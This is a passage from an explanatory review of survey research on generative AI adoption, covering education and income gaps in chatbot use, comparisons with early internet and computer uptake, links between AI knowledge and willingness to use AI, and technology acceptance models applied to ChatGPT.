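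|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February–March 2025 | Ever used ChatGPT | 18% (or less) | 33% | 51–52% | About 33 | 2.8 |
| Brookings, June 2025 | Generative AI for personal purposes | 46% | 60% | 67% | 21 | 1.5 |
| USAFacts, June 2025 | AI use by anyone in the household | 46.1% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 29 | 1.6 |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI in everyday life | 50% (or less) | 60% | 78% | 28 | 1.6 |

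The ratio is much higher for ChatGPT than for AI in general. In the Brookings survey, 74% of people who used AI for personal purposes used it for internet searches or browsing, so someone who only reads the AI answers in a search engine could count as a user in that survey but not in Pew's. A household measure also counts people whose children or partners are the only users.

The American gap may not have been closing in 2025. NORC found that personal use rose from 39% to 50% among people with a high school education or less between April and November, and from 59% to 78% among graduates, so the gap widened from 20 points to 28. Each wave had only about 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, split three ways, so chance could account for a change of this size. A larger Pew survey of workers also found a wider gap, both in points and as a ratio. According to The Spokesman-Review, the share of workers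 who do at least some of their work with AI rose from 20% to 28% among graduates between 2024 and 2025, and from 13% to 16% among other workers.

Gottfried and colleagues break down chatbot use in 2026 by income rather than education. They found that 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. They define middle income as two-thirds to twice the median, or roughly $51,900 to $155,600 a year for a household of three, after adjusting for local prices. Brookings found that professional use rises proportionally more steeply with income, from 9% of people earning under $30,000 to 34% of those earning $100,000 or more.

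As with age, the groups that use AI more are not more optimistic about it. NORC found that 54% of graduates thought AI would make society worse, about the same as the 52% of people with a high school education or less. The gap is wider by income when people are asked about their own lives. In Pew's 2026 survey, 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 17% of lower-income adults.

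### The internet at a similar level of use

New technologies usually reach educated people first, so a gap in AI use is expected. To judge whether the gap is unusually large or small, Watanabe compares it with the gap in internet use, based on the same European survey, three-month period and three education levels.

Watanabe matches each country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 to the year when internet use in that country was closest to it, and excludes countries with no year within five percentage points. Watanabe then calculates the gap between the high and low education groups for both technologies, in percentage points and as a ratio, and subtracts the internet gap from the AI gap. A negative result means that AI use is less unequal than internet use was.

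In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025. Internet use there was closest to that level in 2003, at 36.6%. In 2025, 50.6% of people with high education and 20.2% of those with low education used generative AI, a gap of about 30 points. In 2003, the internet rates for the same education levels were 71.2% and 14.9%, a gap of about 56 points, or about 26 points wider than the AI gap.

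Sixteen of the 35 countries had matching data for the early internet. In 15 of them the education gap in percentage points was smaller for AI, and in 13 the ratio was smaller too. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet, and the median ratios were about 2.8 and 3.9.

| Country | AI use in 2025 | Matched internet use | Point gap, AI | Point gap, internet | Ratio, AI | Ratio, internet |
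|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 37.9% | 36.6% (2003) | 30 | 56 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Portugal | 38.7% | 39.6% (2007) | 49 | 66 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Malta | 46.5% | 45.3% (2007) | 57 | 63 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| North Macedonia | 22.0% | 21.1% (2004) | 33 | 33 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Romania | 17.8% | 20.9% (2006) | 31 | 64 | 4.1 | 38.7 |

If AI gaps were as likely to be larger as smaller, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the ratio result is fragile. Watanabe also tries dropping the five countries whose matched year was the first in their internet data, because an earlier, unrecorded year might have been a better match. Nine of the remaining 11 still have a smaller ratio for AI, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance 6.5% of the time. The missing years are a real concern only for Estonia, since in the other four countries the first recorded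 internet rate was already below the AI rate. Requiring a match within 2.5 points instead of five weakens the result more. Seven of the ten countries left have a smaller ratio for AI, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about a third of the time.

Ratios are also unreliable when very few people in the low group use a technology. Only 1.7% of Romanians with low education used the internet in 2006, which gives the ratio of 38.7 in the table. If the true rate were 2.7%, the ratio would be about 24. One odd country matters little here, because the method counts how many countries have a smaller ratio and takes a median, and the result holds when any single country is left out. The bigger problem is that there are only 16 countries, so two or three exceptions are enough to put the conclusion in doubt.

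The fall in the point gap is much more robust, but its size is uncertain because Europe has more graduates now. Suppose 15% of adults had degrees in the mid-2000s, and 75% of graduates and 28% of everyone else used the internet, or about 35% of all adults. Now suppose 35% of adults have degrees today and 35% use AI. If graduates are still 2.7 times as likely as others to use the technology, the rates must be about 59% and 22%. The gap would have fallen from 47 points to 37 only because there are more graduates.

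Watanabe tried two ways of allowing for the growth in degrees. Matching on the rate among people with medium education gave a median fall of 10 points across eight countries. Adjusting the old internet figures to today's mix of education levels gave a fall of 11.5 points across seven. These results suggest that the growth in degrees could account for more than half of the original 28-point fall, but they don't show the exact share because both methods also change which countries and years are compared.

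Pupils distort the comparison less than they distort the 2025 figures alone, because they were also heavy users of the internet, with a median rate of 85.7% in the matched years. When Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54, which leaves out most students and all pensioners, the gap in percentage points was smaller for AI than for the internet in all 12 countries with a match, by a median of 21.7 points. Among people aged 55 to 74, it was smaller for AI in all 18 countries with a match.

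Technologies that arrive after the internet don't automatically have smaller education gaps, even though people are by then used to computers. At a similar level of use, internet banking had a larger ratio gap than the internet in 12 of 15 countries, and about the same point gap. Internet banking is only one example, though, so later technologies may still tend to have smaller gaps.

The 19 countries without a match are a larger limitation. They include Germany, France, Italy and Poland, four of the EU's five most populous countries, as well as the Nordic countries. In nearly all of the 19, internet use was already well above the 2025 rate of AI use when the data begin. The results therefore describe mainly southern and eastern Europe, where the internet arrived later, and the early internet may have been less unequal elsewhere. Higher AI use will make some of the 19 easier to match. Norway's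 rate of AI use reached 69% in 2026, and its internet data may well include a year near that level.

Watanabe also did not pre-register the study, which would have meant publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. According to the author's private records, the plan was written about six minutes before the first draft of the results, when the author had already seen some of the data and expected a smaller gap. A researcher can choose among many reasonable ways of matching years and measuring gaps, and can unintentionally favour those that give the expected answer. Watanabe reports all the variations and provides the data and code, which helps guard against this. The point gap is smaller in every variation that compares AI with the internet, so selective choices are unlikely to have produced that result, but the ratio result holds by a much narrower margin.

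### Personal computers in 1984

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found no such improvement when they compared generative AI with the personal computer. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, using the wording of a government survey that asked about computers in 1984. They matched the technologies by time since launch, counting from the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. Use at work varied with education in almost the same way for both.

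| Education of workers | Used generative AI for work, 2024 | Used a computer for work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |

Workers with a bachelor's degree were 2.0 times as likely to use AI as those with less education, close to the earlier ratio of 2.1 for computer use.

Bick and colleagues drew their respondents from a commercial online panel of volunteers and weighted them to match official labour statistics. Their estimate that 29% of people this age used ChatGPT was close to the 27% in a Pew survey earlier that year. The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026 raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%, so the rates by education may have changed somewhat too. An update, *The State of Generative AI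 Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), put overall use at 54.6%.

Comparing two technologies' education gaps at the same time since launch measures something different from comparing them at the same level of use. Suppose one technology reaches 30% of people in two years and another takes ten. Comparing them after two years shows how far ahead graduates were at that moment, which matters if early users gain a lasting advantage in the job market. But the faster technology will tend to have a larger gap in percentage points and a smaller ratio between graduates' and non-graduates' use, because more people use it. Comparing both at 30% removes the difference in speed and shows whether one spread more unequally than the other, though the societies being compared may be decades apart.

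In this case, though, speed can't explain why Bick and colleagues and Watanabe reached different results. About 26.5% of American workers used AI for their jobs in 2024, and 25% had used computers for theirs in 1984, so the work comparison is also made at nearly the same level of use. The remaining differences are in who and what the studies cover. Bick and colleagues look at American workers and computers at work, while Watanabe looks at all Europeans aged 16 to 74 and internet use anywhere.

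Cost may be part of the answer. Using the internet at home in 2003 required a computer and a subscription, whereas many chatbots are free and work on a phone people already own. Bick and colleagues found that 34% of respondents used AI outside work in 2024, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. Employers usually pay for technology used at work, so low prices would do less to narrow the gap there. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither tests it.

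### Jobs, income, awareness and skills

Graduates are more likely to have desk jobs where a chatbot is useful, which explains part of the gap. In the Brookings survey, graduates were 2.8 times as likely as people with only a high school education to use AI professionally (33% against 12%), but only 1.5 times as likely to use it personally. The professional rates also include people without a job, who are more common among the less educated. Still, the 21-point gap in personal use is hard to explain by people's jobs, unless they start using AI at work and then use it at home too.

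Jobs don't fully explain AI use at work either. Economists have scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores explain only about half of the variation in use across workers. Some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption in Europe and the United States is also closely linked to whether firms encourage it.

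Income is difficult to separate from education because graduates earn more. The best evidence comes from Germany. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with the browsing records of 1,376 people during ChatGPT's first 11 months. Younger and more educated people were more likely to use ChatGPT, but the researchers found no effect of gender or income. The American income gaps are raw differences between richer and poorer people, while the German analysis included education, age and other characteristics alongside income. The income gap may therefore largely reflect education, at least in a country and a period in which anyone online could use ChatGPT for free.

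Tracking avoids the problem of people forgetting or denying that they used a chatbot. But the sample was unusual, since everyone in it had agreed to let a company record their browsing. In an earlier version of the study, *Who are the users of ChatGPT?* (2023), only 135 of 1,068 people visited the ChatGPT website over eight months, and half of those 135 spent less than 12 minutes there in total. With so few users, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of income.

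Both versions also found that people in full-time work used ChatGPT less. The researchers had expected this because busy people have less time to learn new tools. But the software ran on people's personal computers and phones, so it would have missed ChatGPT use on office computers. For the same reason, the study may understate the lead of graduates, who are more likely to have office jobs.

Less educated people have also heard less about chatbots. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults with a postgraduate degree had heard a lot about ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those with a high school education or less. But most people at every level of education had heard at least a little, so lack of awareness can explain only part of the gap in use. Since 18% of the least educated group had used ChatGPT and more than half had heard of it, fewer than 36% of those who had heard of it had used it,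 compared with at least 52% among postgraduates. That leaves a gap of at least 16 points among people who knew of ChatGPT. Eurostat found that only 9% of non-users in the EU gave not knowing about the tools as their main reason for not using them.

How much people have heard about ChatGPT could still matter, but people also learn about it by using it, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Graduates' greater trust in AI may likewise be a cause or a result of their using it. NORC found that 61% of graduates had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 41% of people with a high school education or less.

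The remaining possible explanation is skills and habits of mind. Using a chatbot means putting a request into words and judging the answer, which is much of what higher education trains people to do. This would fit the finding that the American ratio gap is wider for ChatGPT than for AI in general, some of which takes no effort to use. In the German study, people who enjoy thinking hard about problems and those who had recently written letters or emails also differed from others in their use of ChatGPT, even after accounting for education. But the researchers asked only in which areas of life, such as work or private life, people had written a letter or email in the past six months, and did not test how well they write. A proper test would measure reading, writing and digital skills directly and compare chatbot use between graduates and equally skilled people without a degree.

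## Does knowing more about AI make people more willing to use it?

The answer depends on what kind of knowledge a survey measures. Americans who have heard a lot about AI are more optimistic about it than those who have heard a little. But in a series of studies published in 2025, people who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge were mostly less willing to use AI or to have it do things for them. For ChatGPT, that link is weak and uncertain.

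In February 2026, 48% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The table shows how the first two groups expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years.

| | Positive | Equally both | Negative | Not sure | Positive, among those with an opinion | Negative, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
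| Heard a lot | 29% | 28% | 31% | 12% | 33% | 35% |
| Heard a little | 17% | 27% | 31% | 24% | 22% | 41% |

People who had heard a lot were 12 percentage points more likely than the less aware group to expect a benefit and 12 points less likely to be unsure, but the same share of both groups (31%) expected harm. The less aware group is more negative only when people who were unsure are left out.

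Men have heard more about AI than women and are also more optimistic about it, but this explains little of the difference in optimism between people who have heard a lot about AI and those who have heard a little. Men make up about 57% of the first group and 44% of the second, and 29% of men expect a benefit, compared with 17% of women. The different mix of men and women would therefore produce a gap of less than two percentage points (0.13 × 12). Income probably explains some of the rest, because richer people have heard more about AI and are more hopeful about it.

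Awareness of AI has become a less useful measure as it has spread. In December 2022, 26% of people had heard a lot about AI, and 96% have now heard at least a little. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as "a lot". A person may have seen hundreds of headlines about AI and jobs without learning how a chatbot works.

### Self-rated and tested knowledge

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge can be almost unrelated to their test scores. For *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) gave 514 members of an online panel in Germany 107 multiple-choice questions about AI and kept the best 51 for the final test. The same people rated their AI abilities from 0 to 10 on ten items. The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

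With 514 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.13. Imprecise measurement doesn't explain the weak correlation either, since correcting for the reliability of the two scales (0.83 for the test and 0.77 for the self-ratings) raises it only to 0.05. The test does seem to measure something real, since its scores correlated at 0.58 with answers to 12 questions from earlier tests.

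The correlation could be higher among the general public. The German respondents were 33 on average, about half had a degree, and a fifth worked or studied in computing. A sample with more people who know almost nothing about AI, and are aware of it, would probably show a higher correlation. Still, a survey that finds people who consider themselves knowledgeable are keen on AI and another that finds people with high test scores are reluctant could both be right.

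### Lower scores, greater willingness

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel compared people's knowledge of AI with their receptivity, meaning their inclination to use AI or to welcome it in the world around them. Of 301 people the researchers polled online, 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted that they would want to use it less. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

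Across seven studies, people who knew more about AI were mostly less willing to use it. The last column of the table shows how much willingness changed with each additional correct answer on a knowledge test, except in the first row. The test had 25 questions in Studies 2, 4 and 6, and 17 in Studies 3, 5 and 7.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI | About 6 points lower for each doubling of a country's AI talent score |
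| 2 | 234 students | Would use a chatbot for four assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans, with quotas | Prefer AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prefer AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
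| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Prefer AI to a person for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

The size of the link varies between studies. In Study 5, people who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) above average were about 0.2 points less willing than those who scored one standard deviation below. In Study 4, the difference was about 0.9 points.

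The studies also measure different kinds of receptivity. Studies 1 and 5 measure general attitudes, while Studies 4, 6 and 7 measure whether people would rather have AI or another person do something. Only Studies 2 and 3 cover respondents' own use of tools such as ChatGPT.

The comparison of countries is the weakest evidence about individuals, because a pattern between countries need not hold between people in the same country. Tully and colleagues used each country's talent score from the Global AI Index, which combines AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. They compared the scores with an Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, which asked people whether they agreed, for example, that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement fell by about six points for each doubling of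 the score, or by less than four after adjusting for the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy.

In the student study, participants read a page of text written by ChatGPT and said how far they would use such a tool for their own assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Those with higher test scores were less willing. But people who know more about AI also tend to know more about other subjects (the correlation was 0.51 in Study 3), so the high scorers may have been less willing because they were stronger students who needed less help.

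In Study 3, Tully and colleagues asked respondents how often in the previous six months they had used image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly). People who answered 15 of the 17 AI knowledge questions correctly averaged about 0.45 points lower than people who answered ten correctly. The link remained, at −0.11 points per correct answer, after controlling for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology. Knowledge by itself accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use.

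ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot made by the US company Anthropic, drafted the 17-question test, and some of the questions are debatable. One asks where AI typically excels and counts "creativity" as wrong. Another accepts "general AI" but not "strong AI" as the name for a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, although many people use the terms interchangeably. People who are impressed by AI's creativity would lose a mark on the first question, and they may also be keener to use AI. But this can't fully explain the link, because it remains when Tully and colleagues count only the technical questions, which include neither of these two.

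### Does AI seem magical to people who know less?

Tully and colleagues suggest that AI appeals more to people who don't understand how it works. AI can now do things that seem to require human qualities, such as telling a funny story. Someone who knows that a language model learns patterns from a huge amount of text can see how it might write a joke without having a sense of humour. To someone who doesn't know this, the joke may seem magical, and the resulting awe makes AI more attractive.

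In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But in Study 4, seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 drop in willingness per correct answer. In Study 5, seeing AI as magical and feeling awe at it together accounted for 0.02 to 0.05, which could be the whole drop of 0.04. These calculations assume that finding AI magical makes people like it, but people who already like AI may be more inclined to call it magical.

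In a more direct test, reported in the paper's appendix, Tully and colleagues gave 1,032 Americans a description of AI-generated music that stressed either its magic or its efficiency, then asked how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. If AI's seeming magical explains why people who know less about it are more willing to use it, that link should be weaker when people think about efficiency. It was slightly weaker, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = .382).

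GW TAI's *Professor Gil Appel Finds Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), a George Washington University news item, presents as a finding that less knowledgeable people attribute qualities such as empathy and humour to AI. This is part of the theory, but none of the seven studies asked people whether they thought AI had these qualities.

Study 7 provides the best support for the theory. Each of the 1,006 participants considered one of two randomly assigned lists of tasks. Both lists covered the same ten fields, but only the tasks on one seemed to require human qualities. In journalism, for example, one group considered writing an opinion piece and the other considered checking facts and sources. With each correct answer, preference for AI over a person fell by 0.12 points for the tasks that seemed to require human qualities and rose by 0.08 points for the others. Compared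 with a person who gave seven correct answers, a person who gave 13 would therefore have a preference for AI about 0.7 points lower for the first kind of task, or about 0.5 points higher for the second.

People use chatbots for both kinds of task. The most common use in the United States is searching for information, which resembles checking facts more than writing an opinion piece. If the pattern in Study 7 applies to chatbots, people who know more about AI may be more willing to use them to search and less willing to use them to write stories. This is only a guess, because Study 7 did not include questions about chatbots.

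The reluctance of more knowledgeable people does not seem to come from a low opinion of AI. In Study 5, they rated it more capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and they were less afraid of its effects on humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6 with 202 people, those with higher scores also thought it more ethical for AI to do the 26 tasks. The capability result is less certain, because a similar follow-up with 203 people found no detectable difference between higher and lower scorers in how capable they thought AI was of those tasks (p = .531).

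### Does the link hold for ChatGPT?

Averaging five kinds of tool can hide differences between them. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from Study 3 and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four tools. About two-thirds of respondents had used a writing assistant in the previous six months. The share who had not used a given tool at all ranged from 65% to 78% across the other four.

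The reanalysis uses ordered logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of giving a higher answer on the five-step scale change with knowledge. A coefficient of −0.090 means that one standard deviation more knowledge, or about 2.3 more correct answers, is associated with about 9% lower odds (e^(−0.090) ≈ 0.91).

| Characteristics held constant | Writing assistants | Other four tools |
|---|---|---|
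| Age, income, general knowledge, desire for autonomy, gender | −0.090 (p = .387) | −0.377 (p < .001) |
| Technology readiness, general knowledge, desire for autonomy, gender | −0.290 (p = .010) | −0.502 (p < .001) |

Inouzhe Valdes also predicted the share of non-users at different levels of knowledge, using the controls in the first row. The predicted share who had not used a writing assistant rises from 27% among people two standard deviations below average knowledge (about eight of 17 answers correct) to 35% among those two above it (all 17 correct). For the other tools, it rises from 50% to 82%.

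These shares follow from the coefficients. When 27% of people are non-users, the odds of being a non-user are 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. Four standard deviations more knowledge multiplies those odds by e^(4 × 0.090), or 1.43, which raises them to 0.53 and the share of non-users to 35%. For the other tools, the odds start at 1 and grow by a factor of e^(4 × 0.377), or about 4.5, which raises the share of non-users from 50% to 82%. The least knowledgeable people were therefore about 1.1 times as likely as the most knowledgeable to have used a writing assistant (73% against 65%), but 2.8 times as likely to have used any given other tool (50% against 18%).

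However, the result for writing assistants depends on the controls. With the controls Tully and colleagues used (second row), the coefficient is −0.290, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the same share of non-users at average knowledge, this coefficient would imply that the share of non-users rises from about 20% to 44% across the same range, instead of from 27% to 35%.

Technology readiness is probably the main reason for the change. People who know more about AI tend to be readier to adopt new technology, and such people use AI tools more. This can hide a negative link between knowledge and use, which appears when researchers compare people who are equally ready to adopt new technology. It makes sense to leave technology readiness out when describing whether people who know more about AI use ChatGPT less, because readiness is one of the ways they differ from others. There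 is a case for including it when trying to isolate the effect of knowledge.

It is also not certain that the link is weaker for writing assistants than for the other tools. If the two estimates in each row were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time with the first set of controls and about 10% of the time with the second. These figures are rough because the same people answered both sets of questions. Inouzhe Valdes also acknowledges separating the tools without registering that plan in advance.

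Careless answers could explain part of the link, although neither paper tests this. Someone who clicked at random in Study 3 would get about four of the 17 questions right and average 3 on the five-point scale of use, where the overall average was about 1.8. Even if knowledge and use were unrelated among everyone else, eight such people among the 401 would lower the use score by about 0.04 points per correct answer, nearly half of the drop that Tully and colleagues found. The distortion would be largest for tools that few people use, which fits the stronger link for tools other than writing assistants.

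Random answers could even produce the reversal in Study 7, because they would average near the middle of the scale for both lists of tasks. If careful respondents preferred a person for one list and AI for the other, people answering at random would look unusually keen on AI for the first list and unusually reluctant for the second.

But careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole link. Most of the surveys turned away people who failed an attention check at the start. In the student study, the link remained significant without the students who failed such a check, and Study 6 excluded people who admitted to answering at random.

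### Knowledge of AI ethics and technology degrees

Awareness of ethical problems may affect people differently than technical knowledge does. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about possible uses of AI, none of which was ChatGPT itself. About half considered AI in five professional roles, including lawyer and primary school teacher. The others considered five personal uses related to health, such as medical advice and meal planning. For each use, participants said whether the AI should be developed and whether they would use it. They also answered questions about their knowledge and use of AI.

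Mun and colleagues coded yes as 1 and no as −1, so a change of 0.02 in the average means a change of one percentage point in the share of people who said yes. For personal uses, each additional point on the scale for understanding AI ethics was associated with a drop of 0.05 in support for development and 0.06 in willingness to use the system, or about three percentage points each. For professional roles, support for development fell by 0.04, or two percentage points, but willingness to use the system hardly changed.

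People who used generative AI more often were more accepting. Each step up in frequency was associated with a rise in acceptance of 0.14 to 0.19, or seven to ten percentage points, across both kinds of use and both questions. Ethics and frequency were measured in different units, so this does not show which matters more. For personal uses, people with broader AI skills were not detectably more or less likely to say yes, but they were more confident in their answers.

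Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI consider it more ethical to use. This does not necessarily conflict with the ethics result, because a person can know a lot about how AI works without having thought much about bias or privacy. When Tully and colleagues counted only the test questions about AI's limits and ethics, people with higher scores were again less willing to use AI. Distrust of AI could also come first and lead people to read about its ethical problems.

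Formal education in technology is another kind of knowledge. In 2023, Draxler and colleagues found that among American graduates with technology-related degrees, 66.2% of women and 66.3% of men had used a large language model. Among graduates in other subjects, 28.4% of women and 44.4% of men had. Only about 70 women in the sample had a technology degree, so the survey could have missed a true gender gap of ten points in either direction among technology graduates. Women who chose such a degree were also probably more interested in technology before they began.

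The wider gender gap in the United States has since nearly closed, at least in the share of people who use chatbots. In August 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to have used one. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women used them, and that equal shares used ChatGPT. Men were still 10 points more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (48% against 38%) and 7 points more likely to use one daily. Women evidently did not need to hear as much about chatbots as men did to use them at nearly the same rate.

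### What would happen if people learned more?

People learn about AI by using it, so knowledge and use should go together even if knowledge has no effect on willingness. Education should also link the two. Graduates use chatbots more than other people do, and in the German study by Markus and colleagues, people with a degree averaged 31.0 points on the knowledge test, compared with 26.9 for those without one.

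This weakens the case that awareness makes people optimistic, since people who like AI probably use it more and pay more attention to news about it. It could also explain why the frequent users in Mun and colleagues' study were more accepting. But it makes the negative link in Study 3 harder to dismiss, because if use and education both push knowledge and use in the same direction, the true effect of knowledge could be more negative than the observed link.

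That argument holds only if no other factor, such as careless answers or personality, has the opposite effect. For example, people who like to check how things work may learn more about AI and also take longer to trust it. Study 3 did not record education, although its general knowledge test is a partial substitute. Baumann and colleagues found no detectable link between digital skills and acceptance of AI decisions in Switzerland, so the broader skills that come with education may matter less for acceptance than for use.

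An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a course on AI or on another subject, then tracking their use of chatbots for several months. Tully and colleagues call for research on how teaching people about AI affects their willingness to use it, but warn that it is hard to change people's knowledge of AI much in a short time.

The content of the course would probably matter too. If Tully and colleagues are right, a lesson on how a language model produces jokes should make people less eager to have it write a funny speech. The same lesson might not make them less willing to have it check a spreadsheet, and could make them more willing. A practical lesson on writing good requests might increase use by helping people get better answers.

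## How far does expected usefulness explain who wants to use ChatGPT?

In surveys, people who expect ChatGPT to be useful are much more likely to say they want to use it, and perceived usefulness is usually among the strongest predictors of intention. But part of this link comes from how researchers ask the questions. The best non-survey evidence also suggests that usefulness explains little of young people's lead over older people.

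### The technology acceptance model and UTAUT

Most of this research builds on the technology acceptance model, which the American researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people's intention to use a technology depends on its perceived usefulness and its perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take no effort. Ease also makes a system seem more useful, as Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, explain, and characteristics such as age affect intention by way of the two beliefs. As equations:

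usefulness = *a* × ease + *b* × age + other characteristics + a constant

intention = *c* × usefulness + *d* × ease + a constant

Age appears only in the first equation. If the model is right, a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who find ChatGPT equally useful and equally easy to use should be equally willing to use it.

In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It adds two beliefs to usefulness and ease. One is about whether people who matter to the respondent think they should use the technology, and the other is about whether the respondent has the knowledge, equipment and help to do so. Many researchers also add attitude, a general judgement of whether using the technology is a good idea, as a step between beliefs and intention. Lee, Jones-Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is using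 ChatGPT and why?*, start from a version like this:

attitude = *p* × usefulness + *q* × ease + *r* × other people's opinions + *s* × available help + a constant

intention = *t* × attitude + a constant

use = *u* × intention + *v* × available help + a constant

The last equation comes from the original theory, because Lee and colleagues measured intention but not use.

In UTAUT, age, gender and experience change how much each belief matters. The coefficient on usefulness therefore becomes something like *p* + *m* × age instead of a fixed number *p*. Venkatesh and colleagues found that usefulness mattered more to men and younger workers, and that ease of use mattered more to women, older workers and people with little experience of the technology.

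Researchers often want to know how much of an age difference in intention comes from a difference in perceived usefulness. Take an invented example, in which 25-year-olds average 3.8 on a five-point scale of intention and 65-year-olds average 2.6, a gap of 1.2 points. The younger group also rates ChatGPT as more useful, at 4.0 against 3.0. A regression on everyone's answers gives

intention = 0.7 × usefulness − 0.0125 × age + 1.3125.

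The part of the gap explained by usefulness is 0.7 × (4.0 − 3.0), or 0.7 points. The direct part, which would remain if both groups found ChatGPT equally useful, is 0.0125 × 40, or 0.5 points. Usefulness therefore accounts for 58% of the 1.2-point gap.

This split depends on the coefficient of 0.7 being accurate. If people who already like ChatGPT tend to call it useful, 0.7 overstates the effect of usefulness. If the true effect were 0.3, usefulness would explain only 0.3 points, and the other 0.9 would need a different explanation.

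### American adults in February 2023

Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,004 US adults from a commercial online panel less than three months after ChatGPT was released. They measured intention to use it by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "I intend to use ChatGPT in the future", including one about paying $20 a month for it. They also extended UTAUT, a model of why people adopt technology, by asking how enthusiastic and how worried people felt about ChatGPT, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

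The last column of the table shows how strongly each belief or feeling was linked to intention through attitude, in standard deviations. The 0.23 for perceived usefulness means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on intention, with the other predictors held constant.

| Predictor | Example of a question or topic | Link to intention through attitude |
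|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | "Using ChatGPT would increase my productivity" | 0.23 |
| Enthusiasm | How enthusiastic people felt | 0.20 |
| Other people's opinions | "People who are important to me think that I should use ChatGPT" | 0.16 |
| Available help | "I have the knowledge necessary to use ChatGPT" | 0.13 |
| Ease | "ChatGPT seems easy to use" | 0.11 |
| Worry, concern and anxiety | How worried, concerned and anxious people felt | −0.07 |
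| Risk compared with benefit | Whether risks outweigh benefits for society, oneself and others | −0.11 |

The published table shows a positive number for negative emotions and a negative number for enthusiasm. The labels are almost certainly swapped, because Lee and colleagues report that enthusiasm was associated with a better attitude and worry with a worse one.

Each number in the last column is the product of two path coefficients, one from the belief to attitude and one from attitude to intention. Attitude explained 62% of the variation in intention. If nothing else in the model affects intention directly, the coefficient from attitude to intention is about 0.8 (the square root of 0.62). The coefficient from usefulness to attitude is then about 0.3 (the 0.23 listed for usefulness, divided by 0.8).

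Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention to use ChatGPT, but its margin over enthusiasm was small enough to be due to chance. On its own, usefulness had a correlation of 0.76 with intention, far higher than its coefficient of 0.23 when the other predictors were included, because people who found ChatGPT useful also tended to find it easy to use, know others who used it and see less risk in it.

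Lee and colleagues also compared the links across demographic groups and found no differences. This goes against UTAUT, in which usefulness should matter more to the young. But only about 150 of the respondents were 65 or over, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. And even if usefulness was about as closely tied to attitude among the old as among the young, the two groups could still have differed in how willing they were to use ChatGPT.

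Most Americans had not used ChatGPT at that point, so many respondents were guessing what it would be like. Some of the questions hardly make sense for people who had never used it. For example, one of the four statements that measured attitude was "I like working with ChatGPT".

### Which predictors hold up in newer surveys?

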